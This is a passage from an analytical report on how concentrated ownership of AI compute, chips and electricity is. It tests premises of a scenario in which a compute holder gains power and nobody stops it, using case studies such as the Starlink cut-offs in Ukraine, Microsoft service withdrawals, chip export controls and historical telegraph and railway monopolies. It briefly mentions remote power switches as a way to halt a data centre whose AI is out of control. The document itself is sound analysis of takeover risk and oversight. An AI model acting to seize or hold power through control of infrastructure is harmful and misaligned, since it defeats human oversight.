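Amazon would have lost a great deal too. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Anthropic used around 58% of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and Amazon could not easily have found another customer that large. Anthropic has since started renting from CoreWeave and agreed to rent a whole Memphis data centre from xAI, a direct competitor, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. OpenAI has added Google and Amazon as partners.

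### How concentrated is it?

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is the sum of squared shares. Akimitsu calculated it for each step of the supply chain, and it can also measure how concentrated the ownership of AI compute is. The table uses the company totals above, Epoch AI's figures for CoreWeave and xAI, and a world total of 20 million.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
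| Google | 5.0 million | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 million | 5% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4.25% | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 2.75% | 8 |
| Total | 15.65 million | 78.25% | 1,265 |

Nobody has a full breakdown of the remaining 22%, but CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so no owner in that group should hold more than about 4.25%. Even if they all held that much, they would add only about 90 points to the index. The index is therefore between about 1,265 and 1,360, roughly what eight equal owners would produce.

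US competition authorities treat a market as moderately concentrated if it scores between 1,000 and 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (The Fashion Law, *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*). Ownership of compute falls in that range, close to the 1,410 that Akimitsu found for cloud services. One merger could push it above that range, because combining owners with percentage shares a and b adds 2ab to the index. Combining Google's and Microsoft's chips would add 875 points and take the total above 2,100. The US Department of Justice considers a rise of more than 100 points significant (*Guideline 1*).

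The seven companies in the table are all American, so companies under US law owned at least 78% of the world's compute. Treating each country as a single owner would raise the index far higher, to above 6,100. Seven rival companies are far from being a single group that could seize power, but one government can give orders to all of them. Premise 1 is therefore much stronger if the holder of the compute is the American state rather than any one firm.

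### Chip designers, TSMC and ASML

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 65% of the 20 million total. Google's TPUs account for almost 20%. Those two shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,600 for chip design, and the remaining 15%, mostly from Amazon, AMD and Huawei, cannot raise it above about 4,850. The index for chip design is more than three times the index for ownership.

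Nvidia has influence over its customers even when it withholds nothing and makes no threats. Hindustan Times' *Google Is Using Nvidia’s Playbook to Build a Rival AI Chip Business* describes companies' fear of crossing Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as an obstacle to Google's efforts to sell them TPUs. Nvidia also guarantees data centres' debts and invests in its own customers, so it can reward loyal customers with credit as well as chips. Google has copied the method, with a $3.2 billion guarantee for Lake Mariner.

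Google does not depend on Nvidia for its AI chips, but it still depends on TSMC, which in turn depends on ASML's machines. Huawei is the main chip designer that does not use TSMC. US export controls bar it from TSMC's factories, so it relies on Chinese ones.

A stoppage at either company would take effect slowly, because existing chips and lithography machines would keep running, at least until the machines needed parts or servicing. A buyer cut off from new chips would lose share as other buyers' stocks grew. If the world's stock grew 3.3-fold in a year, that buyer's share would fall to about 30% of its earlier level. A stoppage that affected all buyers equally would leave their shares unchanged and stop the total from growing.

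TSMC and ASML are also poorly placed to rule others, because each depends on a few customers and on the government of the country where it works. TSMC gets around 70% of its revenue from customers based in North America. Both companies could do enormous harm by stopping supply, but it is hard to see how they could use that to make others obey them. The states that can instruct these companies are better placed to do so.

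### How much electricity, and whose?

Data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's total, according to the IEA. AI accounts for only part of that. Epoch AI's figures for Abilene imply about 864 H100-equivalents for each megawatt that the computing equipment draws. At that rate, the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 would need at least 18 gigawatts, about the output of eighteen large nuclear reactors. The true figure is higher because older chips need more power for the same work and the estimate leaves out cooling.

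This world total is small, but a single one-gigawatt site can need as much electricity as a large city, and the local grid may have no spare capacity for it. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would supply roughly 1.5 million American homes.

Developers care more about the wait for a grid connection than about the price of electricity. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy built a financial model of a 100-megawatt American data centre and found that a one-year delay would cost it more than $500 million over its lifetime, over 5% of its total value. Doubling its electricity price would cost less. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a year's delay would cost a gigawatt site more than $5 billion. In most places a utility or public authority decides when a site gets connected, which gives it power over the owner.

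Broadband Breakfast's *Hyperscale Data Centers to Reach 67% of Global Capacity by 2031* (2026) reports that hyperscalers control 48% of the world's data-centre capacity and own the facilities for nearly 60% of that. They therefore own the buildings for about 29% of the world's capacity and lease the rest of what they control.

The large technology companies own even less of the electricity supply. They usually buy power through long contracts with power companies. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island for twenty years, but Constellation Energy owns the reactor and is paying to restart it. Some are moving closer to ownership. Alphabet, Google's parent, agreed in December 2025 to buy Intersect, a developer of power plants and data centres, for $4.75 billion.

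Other operators put gas turbines on the site, as at Abilene and xAI's data centres in Memphis. This shortens the wait for power, protects the data centre from problems on the grid and makes it independent of the grid operator. But the data centre then depends on a gas company and its pipeline, on suppliers of spare parts, and on the environmental regulator that issues its air-pollution permit.

### Who may turn a site off

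Texas has gone furthest in setting legal rules for cutting power to large customers during shortages. Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025, covers customers that want 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must install equipment that lets the utility cut their supply during an emergency, when operators are already ordering blackouts for other customers. When a shortage is close, the grid operator can also tell large sites with backup generators to switch to them or use less electricity.

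These powers apply only when the grid is short of electricity, and an official who used them to punish a company for its politics would be breaking the law. But a state that has required every new large data centre to install a remote switch can physically shut them all down, and a government willing to ignore the legal limits could misuse that ability. The switches would also be the quickest way for a lawful government to stop a data centre whose owner or AI was out of control.

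The US government's authority is more scattered. States regulate retail electricity sales, which include most utilities' sales to data centres, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale sales and transmission between states. FERC has little authority over the main Texas grid, which barely connects to the rest of the country. In October 2025 the energy secretary proposed that FERC regulate how customers above 20 megawatts connect to the transmission network. In December FERC ordered PJM, the grid operator for thirteen eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, to write rules for data centres that share a site with a power plant.

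The strongest federal power is the long-standing section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which allows the energy secretary, in an emergency, to order power plants to run and utilities to deliver electricity where it is needed. During a winter storm in January 2026, the secretary used it to let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centres. The section does not let the government take over the computers, but an operator that lost the use of its generators in a shortage might have to shut down anyway.

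Together, these rules make the chip owner's position weaker than it appears from the ownership figures. For example, Google can own a quarter of the world's AI compute and still depend on a utility in Iowa for electricity.

### Bills and votes

Data centres may raise other customers' electricity bills. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available, through an auction whose cost is passed on to all customers. Its independent market monitor calculated that the auction for 2025–26 cost $14.7 billion, and would have cost about $5.4 billion without existing and expected data centres. Broadband Breakfast reports a US Energy Information Administration estimate that data centres' demand could raise electricity prices by up to 79% by 2027 in the worst-affected parts of Texas.

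The bills have helped to create local opposition to data centres. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted $18 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked by March 2025 and another $46 billion that it had delayed. These totals overstate the loss of capacity, because a delayed project may still go ahead and a blocked one may move to another county. But a year's delay is expensive, as the model of a 100-megawatt site shows, and a developer who moves usually has to start again in the queue for a grid connection.

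In the November 2026 elections, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of the 41 local measures decided, according to a Ballotpedia count cited by Heffernan (2026) in *The Week Ahead on Wall Street*. New York had enacted a pause in July, and the governors-elect of Texas and Georgia had both campaigned for moratoriums. A bill in Congress would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on AI products and workers' protection, but it has not got past committee. An index of semiconductor shares fell more than 12% on 5 November, and the Associated Press linked the fall to fears of such moratoriums. Heffernan, an investor who thinks AI shares are a good buy, called the fall an overreaction and doubts that the bill will pass within two years.

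These votes are some of the better evidence against premise 5, that nobody stops the holder in time. Voters in those places had no control over chips or models, but they did have a say over land and electricity. Their votes are much less useful against compute that already exists. A moratorium on new sites also protects the owners of existing sites from competition, so it could raise the five hyperscalers' share even as it slows their expansion.

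### Models and training without a landlord

The most obvious alternative for a customer whose AI supplier refuses service is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months, a gap in capability about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, but it is small enough that a business could usually carry on with an open model if it lost access to a leading closed one.

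Using an open model protects a business from the model's maker, but much less from the owners of chips. A hospital might manage with a few machines of its own, but a service with millions of users would have to rent them, probably from one of the same five companies or a smaller rival. The developer of an open model can also keep its next one private.

Training no longer has to happen in one building either. Google trained the largest version of its first Gemini model, in 2023, across several data centres. This is difficult because chips normally exchange results after every step, so a slow link delays them all. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, reduces the traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for several hundred steps, then send the others only the total change in its parameters. The sites combine their changes and continue from the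 shared result.

Prime Intellect, an AI start-up, used a version of this method in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines spread over three continents. The model was small compared with Meta's largest open model of that year, which had 405 billion, but the training run showed that people without a giant cluster can pool the machines they have. When one company instead spreads training over its own sites, ownership stays as concentrated as before, and the project becomes harder for a regulator, a hostile state or a local power cut to stop.

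Epoch AI estimates that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. Each run would need some tens of thousands of H100-equivalents, which many cloud companies, governments and groups of universities could assemble. The five hyperscalers therefore don't control who can build a model like the best one of 2023. At most, they control who can build the best model now and serve it to hundreds of millions of people.

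### From a share to power

The owners need outside funding. PYMNTS found that the five hyperscalers' latest quarterly spending was $31.8 billion more than their operations had generated, and that only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports one analyst's forecast that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will spend about $600 billion more than they generate through 2028. In a November survey by Bank of America, more than half of the fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months. Companies that have to borrow to keep up must take into account that frightening their customers or their government would make borrowing harder.

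A hyperscaler also cannot withhold its whole share of compute from other people, because it uses some or all of that compute itself. Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and some of that runs Google's own Gemini models for businesses. So Google could deny other people at most about an eighth of the world's AI compute, half of its 25% share. Meta has 11% but no cloud business, so it has no cloud customers to cut off.

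The index of concentration also does not measure how easily customers could switch suppliers. Electricity regulators use a more direct test, the residual supply index, which is (C − s)/D, where C is total capacity, s is one supplier's capacity and D is demand. If the result is below 1, the other suppliers cannot meet demand on their own, and the supplier is called pivotal. When all capacity is in use, C equals D and even a supplier with 1% of capacity is pivotal. When a quarter of capacity is idle, a supplier is pivotal only if it has more than a quarter of the total.

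Compute in 2026 is much closer to the first case. The Epoch Brief estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold, though it calls the comparison rough. Rental prices for chips had risen by about 30% by May. A large customer that lost its supplier would have had trouble finding replacement capacity at any price, so premise 2 currently holds well, for small cloud companies as well as for Google. It could weaken quickly if spending on new data centres overtook demand.

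The shortage that makes a cloud company's threat to refuse service credible also makes it easy to replace a lost customer, so refusing costs the company less. The company could use this advantage to get a higher price, a longer contract or a stake in the customer's business, but not much more. If it demanded political obedience, a government could cut off its electricity as well as send the police. The five companies would probably have to act together to resist that, but they are rivals, and American competition law forbids them to agree on whom to refuse.

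## Recent cases of suppliers and states cutting off digital services

Since 2022, suppliers and governments have restricted digital services or advanced chips to two armies, an oil refiner, an official of an international court and all of China. These cases test whether users can switch supplier (premise 2), whether a cut-off makes them obey (premise 3) and whether anyone stops whoever imposes it (premise 5). Most users lost something important but kept the same policy. The clearest exceptions are a pause in Ukrainian drone strikes in October 2026 and an American retreat over chip exports in 2025.

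### Weaponised interdependence

Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponised interdependence* how such power arises without anyone planning it. A new bank or website gains most by connecting to a hub that others already use, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections. American and European banks created SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange payments, in 1973 to avoid depending on a system owned by one New York bank. SWIFT has since become a hub that banks around the world depend on.

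A state can watch what passes through a hub (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect) only if it has legal or physical control of the hub and laws that let it give orders to the hub's operator. Farrell and Newman judge that the United States and its allies could do both in financial messaging, but that on the internet the United States could only collect information, because it had no domestic institutions for demanding that companies shut other states out.

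Their theory is about states, so it is a bad fit for the recent cases in which a company's owner or managers made the decision, or seem to have.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite internet service owned by SpaceX, the rocket company Elon Musk controls. Ukraine's army uses it to fly drones, aim artillery and talk to troops at the front. By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals, about half of them bought by Poland. The Ukrainians hold the terminals, but SpaceX can decide whether and where a terminal connects, and how fast it may move while connected. The company has used all of these controls during the war.

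In September 2022 Ukraine was retaking land around the southern city of Kherson. According to Reuters (2025), Elon Musk told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut Starlink satellite internet coverage there, and staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and a Ukrainian military official said that troops failed to surround a Russian position as a result. Two witnesses differed on whether the outage lasted several hours or several days. The report relies on three people who knew of the order and believed Musk feared a Russian nuclear response. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without naming an error.

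Ukraine took Kherson despite the cut. Musk had attached no demand to it, so the episode is evidence of his power to deny service but of little other power. It is also good evidence for premise 2, since Ukraine had no alternative supplier. Even in 2025 the most advanced rival, the European service OneWeb, had about 650 satellites in low orbit, while SpaceX had more than 7,900.

In February 2025, American negotiators raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine's access to Starlink while pressing it for access to its minerals, according to three sources cited in Shalal and Roulette's *US could cut Ukraine's access to Starlink internet services over minerals*. Musk called this false without offering evidence, according to Kyiv Independent's *Musk denies US threat to cut Starlink over Ukraine minerals deal*. Ukraine signed a minerals agreement at the end of April. By then the United States had also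 temporarily suspended military aid and intelligence sharing, so nobody can isolate the effect of any Starlink threat.

Russian troops were the next to lose service. They had been using Starlink terminals brought in through third countries under the names of front men, and by late 2025 they were fixing them to drones that could strike 80 kilometres behind the lines, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. On 1 February 2026, at the Ukrainian defence minister's request, SpaceX switched off every terminal in Ukraine that was not on a list approved by the ministry, according to The Star's *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026). Ukraine then retook more than 200 square kilometres in under a week, its most successful offensive since the summer of 2023, according to The Insider's *No connection*. The timing suggests that the cut-off helped, though other developments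 at the front may also have contributed.

Russia is replacing Starlink with its own network, Rassvet. The first launches were in March and July 2026, and by November Russia was using the network for military communications over Ukraine, according to Ukrainian intelligence officials cited in Flynn (2026), *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*. Fakti.bg's *Satellite War* adds that the network cannot yet cover Ukraine continuously and that Russia wants 292 satellites in orbit by the end of 2027. So a large state with its own rockets, which kept fighting in the meantime, needed about nine months to get a partial substitute and will need nearly two years to get a full one.

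### The slowdown of October 2026

On 10 October 2026 President Trump publicly complained that Ukraine was still hitting Russian refineries after he had told President Zelensky not to. Trump blamed the strikes for high diesel prices, and midterm elections were three weeks away. Musk wrote that Zelensky had "gone too far".

Four days later Ukrainian drones began to lose their satellite connection whenever they flew faster than about 160 kilometres an hour. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80, and a day after that it rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). Such a cap can make a drone that chases fast targets almost useless, though it does not disconnect a terminal in a trench. SpaceX had introduced speed limits early in 2026 to stop Russian drones, but Ukraine's terminals had been exempt because they could use Starshield, the military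 version of the service. The October change in effect removed that exemption. It came without warning, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026).

Starlink speeds in Ukraine were back to their earlier level by 24 October, after more than a week in which commanders reported lost drones and disrupted missions (Blann and Morton, 2026, *Ukraine's Starlink satellite speeds restored after a week of front-line disruption*). Ukraine's defence ministry put the restored speed at more than 400 kilometres an hour (Krasnolutska, *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after disruptions to military ops*).

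Who gave the order is still in dispute:

- Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, rely on unnamed sources for the claim in their title.
- According to Hindustan Times' *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*, a Wall Street Journal report, Musk gave the order. SpaceX staff then telephoned the White House to agree on a message that the two sides had coordinated beforehand.
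- CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* has Musk speaking to officials several times before the order because he wanted to know what the president thought.
- Musk wrote that the US military and ultimately the president decide any limits. Trump said he didn't know who was responsible, and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the Pentagon had issued no directive.

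The anonymous accounts are easier to reconcile than the public ones. Musk may have sounded out the White House, concluded that the president would be pleased, and acted without a formal order. If so, a private owner used a state's chokepoint based on a guess about what the state wanted. This matters for premise 5 because courts and voters find it hard to stop a decision that nobody admits making.

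Zelensky first responded by telling the Financial Times on 15 October that his forces would resume strikes on refineries, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine to resume refinery strikes after U.S. cuts intelligence sharing, Starlink* (2026). But Hindustan Times' *Ukraine Pauses Strikes on Russian Refineries After Pressure From U.S.*, which began as a Wall Street Journal report, cites two military officials who said that commanders told long-range units in mid-October that the refinery campaign was on hold. Ukraine made no announcement, and Zelensky said that the military had been "a little more careful" but had no order to avoid refineries.

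Ukraine resumed its strikes on Russian oil refineries in November. Kyiv says it never agreed to the 30-day suspension Washington had proposed, according to National Herald's *Ukraine resumes strikes on Russian oil refineries despite Trump's push for truce*.

This is the best recent evidence that denying a digital service can change what a state at war does, but it is weak. The Starlink cap was one of several pressures on Ukraine, which was also short of American interceptor missiles and accused Washington of withholding warnings of Russian attacks. Trump had also called for Zelensky's removal. The pause lasted a few weeks and did Ukraine relatively little harm, since its drones hit other targets in the meantime. Nothing suggests that the same pressure would have made Ukraine give up territory.

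SpaceX was less independent than it appeared, because it had contracts with the US government that Reuters put at about $22 billion. During a quarrel in 2025, Trump threatened to end Musk's contracts and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, but Musk withdrew his threat.

### Microsoft and three of its customers

Three cases from 2025 involve office software and cloud storage, which are much easier to replace than a satellite network.

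In February Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court, but said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official". The two versions differ mainly on who disconnected Khan. In July the court's judges refused to withdraw the warrant. In the autumn the court decided to replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, a German open-source package.

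In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli-Palestinian outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Some Microsoft employees were already protesting about the company's work for Israel's army. In September Microsoft said it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. Nobody had ordered it to do so; it was enforcing its own terms. By then Unit 8200 had already moved the data, according to the Guardian, whose sources said that the unit planned to use Amazon instead. There is no sign that Microsoft's decision changed what the unit did with the recordings.

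Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner, came closest to a stoppage. The European Union sanctioned it on 18 July because Rosneft, a Russian state oil company, owns about 49% of it. Four days later Microsoft cut off its email, messaging and access to its own files. Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law required the cutoff, took the case to the Delhi High Court and set up email with an Indian provider. Microsoft restored the service on 30 July, before the court ruled, and Nayara kept refining Russian oil.

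These cases count against premise 3. A determined customer found a substitute for an email account within days, and an important customer could use a court to get its service back. The cases count less against premise 2 than they seem to, because no comparable substitute exists for a cluster of several hundred thousand chips. They also don't involve surveillance, which Farrell and Newman would stress. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without French consent.

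### Chip export controls and China's reply

In October 2022 the US government stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, without a licence. Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just under the limit. The government tightened the limit a year later, and Nvidia designed another slower chip, the H20. In April 2025 the government required a licence for that too.

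These controls were meant to deny China AI compute, and they largely have. Chinese companies own only a small share of the world's AI compute, even counting smuggled chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the chip ban and never money. Yet Chinese developers make many of the leading open-weight models, which are only a few months behind the best closed ones. The controls have limited how much AI China can run more than they have limited what its best models can do.

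In April 2025, China responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and the magnets that contain them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for several days. In May the United States put more pressure on China by restricting sales of chip-design software to it. The United States lifted those restrictions in early July as part of a deal to resume rare-earth shipments, and later that month it said it would allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China after all. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the chip was part of the agreement on magnets.

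The pattern repeated in the autumn. China announced much broader controls on rare earths in October. The two presidents met at the end of the month, and each side suspended some of its restrictions for a year. China also suspended its ban on gallium exports to the United States.

Of these cases, the magnets most strongly support premise 3. Nearly all the conditions for turning dependence into obedience were present. American factories could not replace the magnets in time, and China lost little income by withholding them. Washington knew what concessions China wanted and could believe that making them would restore supply. China could also withstand the retaliation. If a cloud company tried this on its own government, the government could not replace its services in time, but the company could not withstand the retaliation.

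China then turned down some of the chips it had won access to. Its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials were telling agents that the H200 was not permitted. Three years of US restrictions on chip sales had given Beijing a reason to prefer Huawei's chips, which are worse but which Washington cannot cut off.

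### Anthropic and the US Department of War

Early in 2026 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. To make the company drop these conditions, the department threatened to label it a risk to the military's supply chain and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production.

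Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, giving the military up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth also announced the supply-chain label, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same night. The military could not switch immediately, and the Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Claude during strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's order.

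Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington, DC, declined to suspend a parallel designation while the case over it continued.

By then neither side had directed the other. Anthropic could withhold permission for certain uses, but the government could still seek them from several rivals selling similar models. The government could punish the company but had not made it change its terms. The case has mixed implications for premise 5. It is evidence that a state can quickly hurt a frontier lab that defies it, which makes a takeover by a lab less likely. But the same speed would help a head of state who wanted to remove a lab's objections, and the main obstacle here was a court.

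### Strikes on data centres in the Gulf

The war with Iran also damaged data centres. Amazon said that on 1 March 2026 drones directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that a strike near one of its sites in Bahrain damaged that site. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut off power, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Amazon designs each of its cloud regions as several separate sites so that one can fail without stopping the rest. The Emirati region lost two of its three sites at once, which was more than the design could handle, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

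Amazon could repair the buildings and redirect its customers, but only the Emirates, Bahrain and their American ally could shoot down drones. Owners of compute therefore rely on states for air defence as well as for electricity and permits, and an owner that defied its protector would be exposed to attack. The strikes also make the threat of sabotage behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction more believable, although these were ordinary commercial sites and a rival's most advanced AI project would probably have better defences.

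### Denying and directing, case by case

| Case | Who acted | Power to deny | Power to direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink at Kherson, 2022 | SpaceX, reportedly on Musk's order | High, for hours or days | Untested; no demand |
| Russian terminals, 2026 | SpaceX, at Ukraine's request | High; partial substitute in about nine months | Untested; the war went on |
| Starshield slowdown, 2026 | SpaceX; the decision-maker is in dispute | High, for about ten days | Some; a pause of a few weeks, with other pressures |
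| Criminal Court prosecutor, 2025 | Microsoft, by the AP's account, after US sanctions | Low; he moved to another email service | None; the warrant stood |
| Israeli intelligence unit, 2025 | Microsoft's management | Low; the unit had moved its data | None visible |
| Nayara, 2025 | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | High, for eight days | None |
| US chip controls, from 2022 | US government | High but leaky | Little |
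| Chinese rare-earth controls, 2025 | Chinese government | High within weeks | Clear; Washington relaxed its own controls |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic limited uses; the government retaliated | Low; rivals were available | None on either side by April |

Many of the cases in the table show power to deny service, but few show power to direct others. In those few, a state either acted itself or closely backed the company that acted. No company in the table won a political concession for itself.

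### Compliance that leaves no record

The table probably understates how often threats work, because when a customer gives in to a private warning, neither it nor the supplier has a reason to publicise it. Suppose, for illustration, that suppliers make 100 private threats and 80 customers comply at once. Suppliers cut off 10 of the 20 that refuse, and 2 of those then give way. The public sees 10 cut-offs and a 20% success rate, while the true rate is 82%. If only 5 customers complied at once, and suppliers again cut off 10 of the others and 2 of those gave way, the public would still see a 20% success rate, but the true rate would be 7%.

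The public knows about the October pause only because a few people talked to reporters, and Zelensky denied that there was any order. Suppliers can also comply quietly with their own governments, as Musk may have done when he asked officials what the president was thinking.

Spending on alternatives is easier to observe, because governments have to budget for it. Reuters found that Taiwan was developing its own satellite network partly out of concern about Musk's business interests in China, and that Poland was paying for several satellite systems because its foreign minister wanted backups in wartime. An Italian source wanted assurances that nobody could shut Starlink down or read the data. None of these governments had lost service, but they paid for alternatives or hesitated to rely on Starlink because they thought they might one day be vulnerable to a threat to cut it off.

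## Historical cases of dependence on fuel, transport and communications networks

Taiwan and Poland began paying for alternatives to Starlink before anyone had cut them off. Starlink and the AI build-out are too recent to show how such efforts turn out, but several older networks controlled by a handful of owners were eventually regulated, broken up or replaced.

A past dependence resembles dependence on compute if a few parties controlled the input, users could not replace it quickly, and supplying it required operators who could refuse to work. The operators matter because, under premise 4, somebody or something will do the remaining work and, under premise 5, workers and others fail to stop the holder. No past case fits compute exactly. Historians also write more about dependences that caused trouble, so past cases can show how holders used and lost this kind of power, but not how often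 it arises.

### Britain's telegraph cables

In the late nineteenth century, British firms held a near monopoly on undersea telegraph cables. *Submarine Telegraph Cables* (Headrick and Griset, 2001) attributes this to Britain's advanced industry, its rich capital market, and the demand for messages from its empire and merchant fleet. *The War*, a New Zealand newspaper item from August 1914 (Papers Past), lists 160,000 miles of cable for Britain and 10,000 for Germany. Its figures for all countries total 268,000 miles, which gives Britain about 60%.

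In 1912 a British government committee decided that cutting Germany's cables would be one of the first acts of any war. On 5 August 1914, the day after Britain declared war, a cable ship lifted and cut five German lines off the port of Emden. (A US Department of Defense publication names the ship as the Telconia, while the Offensive Cyber Working Group's *CS Alert* (2021) names the Alert.) Germany could hardly do the same to Britain. According to Oxford's Museum of the History of Science, an enemy would have had to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, though only five to isolate South Africa, and the British owned most of the equipment for cutting and repairing them.

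Germany had seen the danger and built wireless stations in its colonies to bypass the British network, but they were of little use as a backup because enemy forces could reach them. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Wireless Telegraphy* (2014), Australian forces attacked one on the island of New Britain in September 1914, and the British had destroyed those on the Pacific island of Yap by October. Germany could still signal to the United States from a powerful transmitter near Berlin, but it had lost its private lines.

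Britain got more from reading messages than from blocking them. The BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One* describes 180 censors in British offices handling 50,000 messages a day, with another 400 censors in 120 stations overseas. The American company Western Union complained to its government within two weeks about the censorship of Atlantic traffic, but the censorship continued. Papers published by the US State Department (1914) include the British foreign secretary's reply.

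In January 1917 Germany's foreign minister offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. He sent the offer over a line through Britain that the American government had lent Germany for peace talks. British codebreakers read the message, American newspapers printed it on 1 March, and the United States entered the war five weeks later. German submarines had also resumed attacks on neutral shipping, so the telegram was not the only cause. Still, intercepting it helped to bring Britain an ally, while cutting Germany's cables had not made Germany do anything Britain wanted.

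The dependence faded over about fifty years. American, German and French firms competed on the North Atlantic from the 1880s, but elsewhere one British group stayed dominant until the 1920s. The main substitute was shortwave radio, which needed no cable. Together with the Depression, it nearly bankrupted the cable companies in the 1930s.

### American railways

Writers who compare AI with an earlier boom often choose the railways, partly because of the cost. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman does so in Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption*. The United States spent 2.24% of GDP a year on its railways between 1870 and 1890. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia University, projects that American spending on data centres will reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year. Zuckerman allows that this projection could be double the true figure, which would then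 be about 1.8%, below the railways. Ahamed (2026), who wrote a history of the boom, puts railway spending at 2–3% of GDP and says the similarity frightens him.

Zuckerman's argument is mainly political. Only firms with enormous capital could build railways, and only such firms can train leading AI models. Railway owners decided which land would be valuable by choosing where to lay track. He thinks AI companies will be tempted to tilt their systems' answers towards political and business partners. The comparison is weaker here than on cost, because a farmer had no other line to use, whereas a person who distrusts one chatbot can open another. But a farmer could at least see where the track went, while a reader may never notice a slanted answer and so may have no reason to switch.

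The railways also drew on public money and bought political help. The federal government gave about 80 companies 129 million acres, 7% of the continental United States, according to Dame Magazine's *Explain This* (2026). Insiders at the Union Pacific inflated its construction bills through a company called Crédit Mobilier and gave some of that company's shares to members of Congress. The historian Richard White said in an interview with Derek Thompson that the railways created modern political lobbying.

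Railways had the most power over their customers in places with a single line. They often charged more for a short trip from a town with one railway than for a longer trip between cities that several railways served. In 1872 John D. Rockefeller and several railways planned a scheme called the South Improvement Company. Freight rates for oil would rise for everyone, but the refiners in the scheme would get money back, including a payment on every barrel their competitors shipped. Oil producers refused to sell to the members, and the scheme collapsed within weeks. By then Rockefeller's firm had bought 22 of its 26 competitors in Cleveland. Historians disagree about how much the threat contributed to these sales, because Cleveland already had more refineries than its trade could support. If it did contribute, this is an example of a private company using control of transport to make others comply,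 which none of the recent cases of digital cut-offs shows. However, the companies that complied were selling their businesses, which is different from a government changing its policy.

Farmers waited about 35 years for effective regulation of railroad rates. Illinois and other farm states began setting maximum rates in the early 1870s. In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate trips that crossed their borders, and the next year Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate them. The court ruled in 1897 that the commission had no power to set rates, and Congress granted that power only in 1906.

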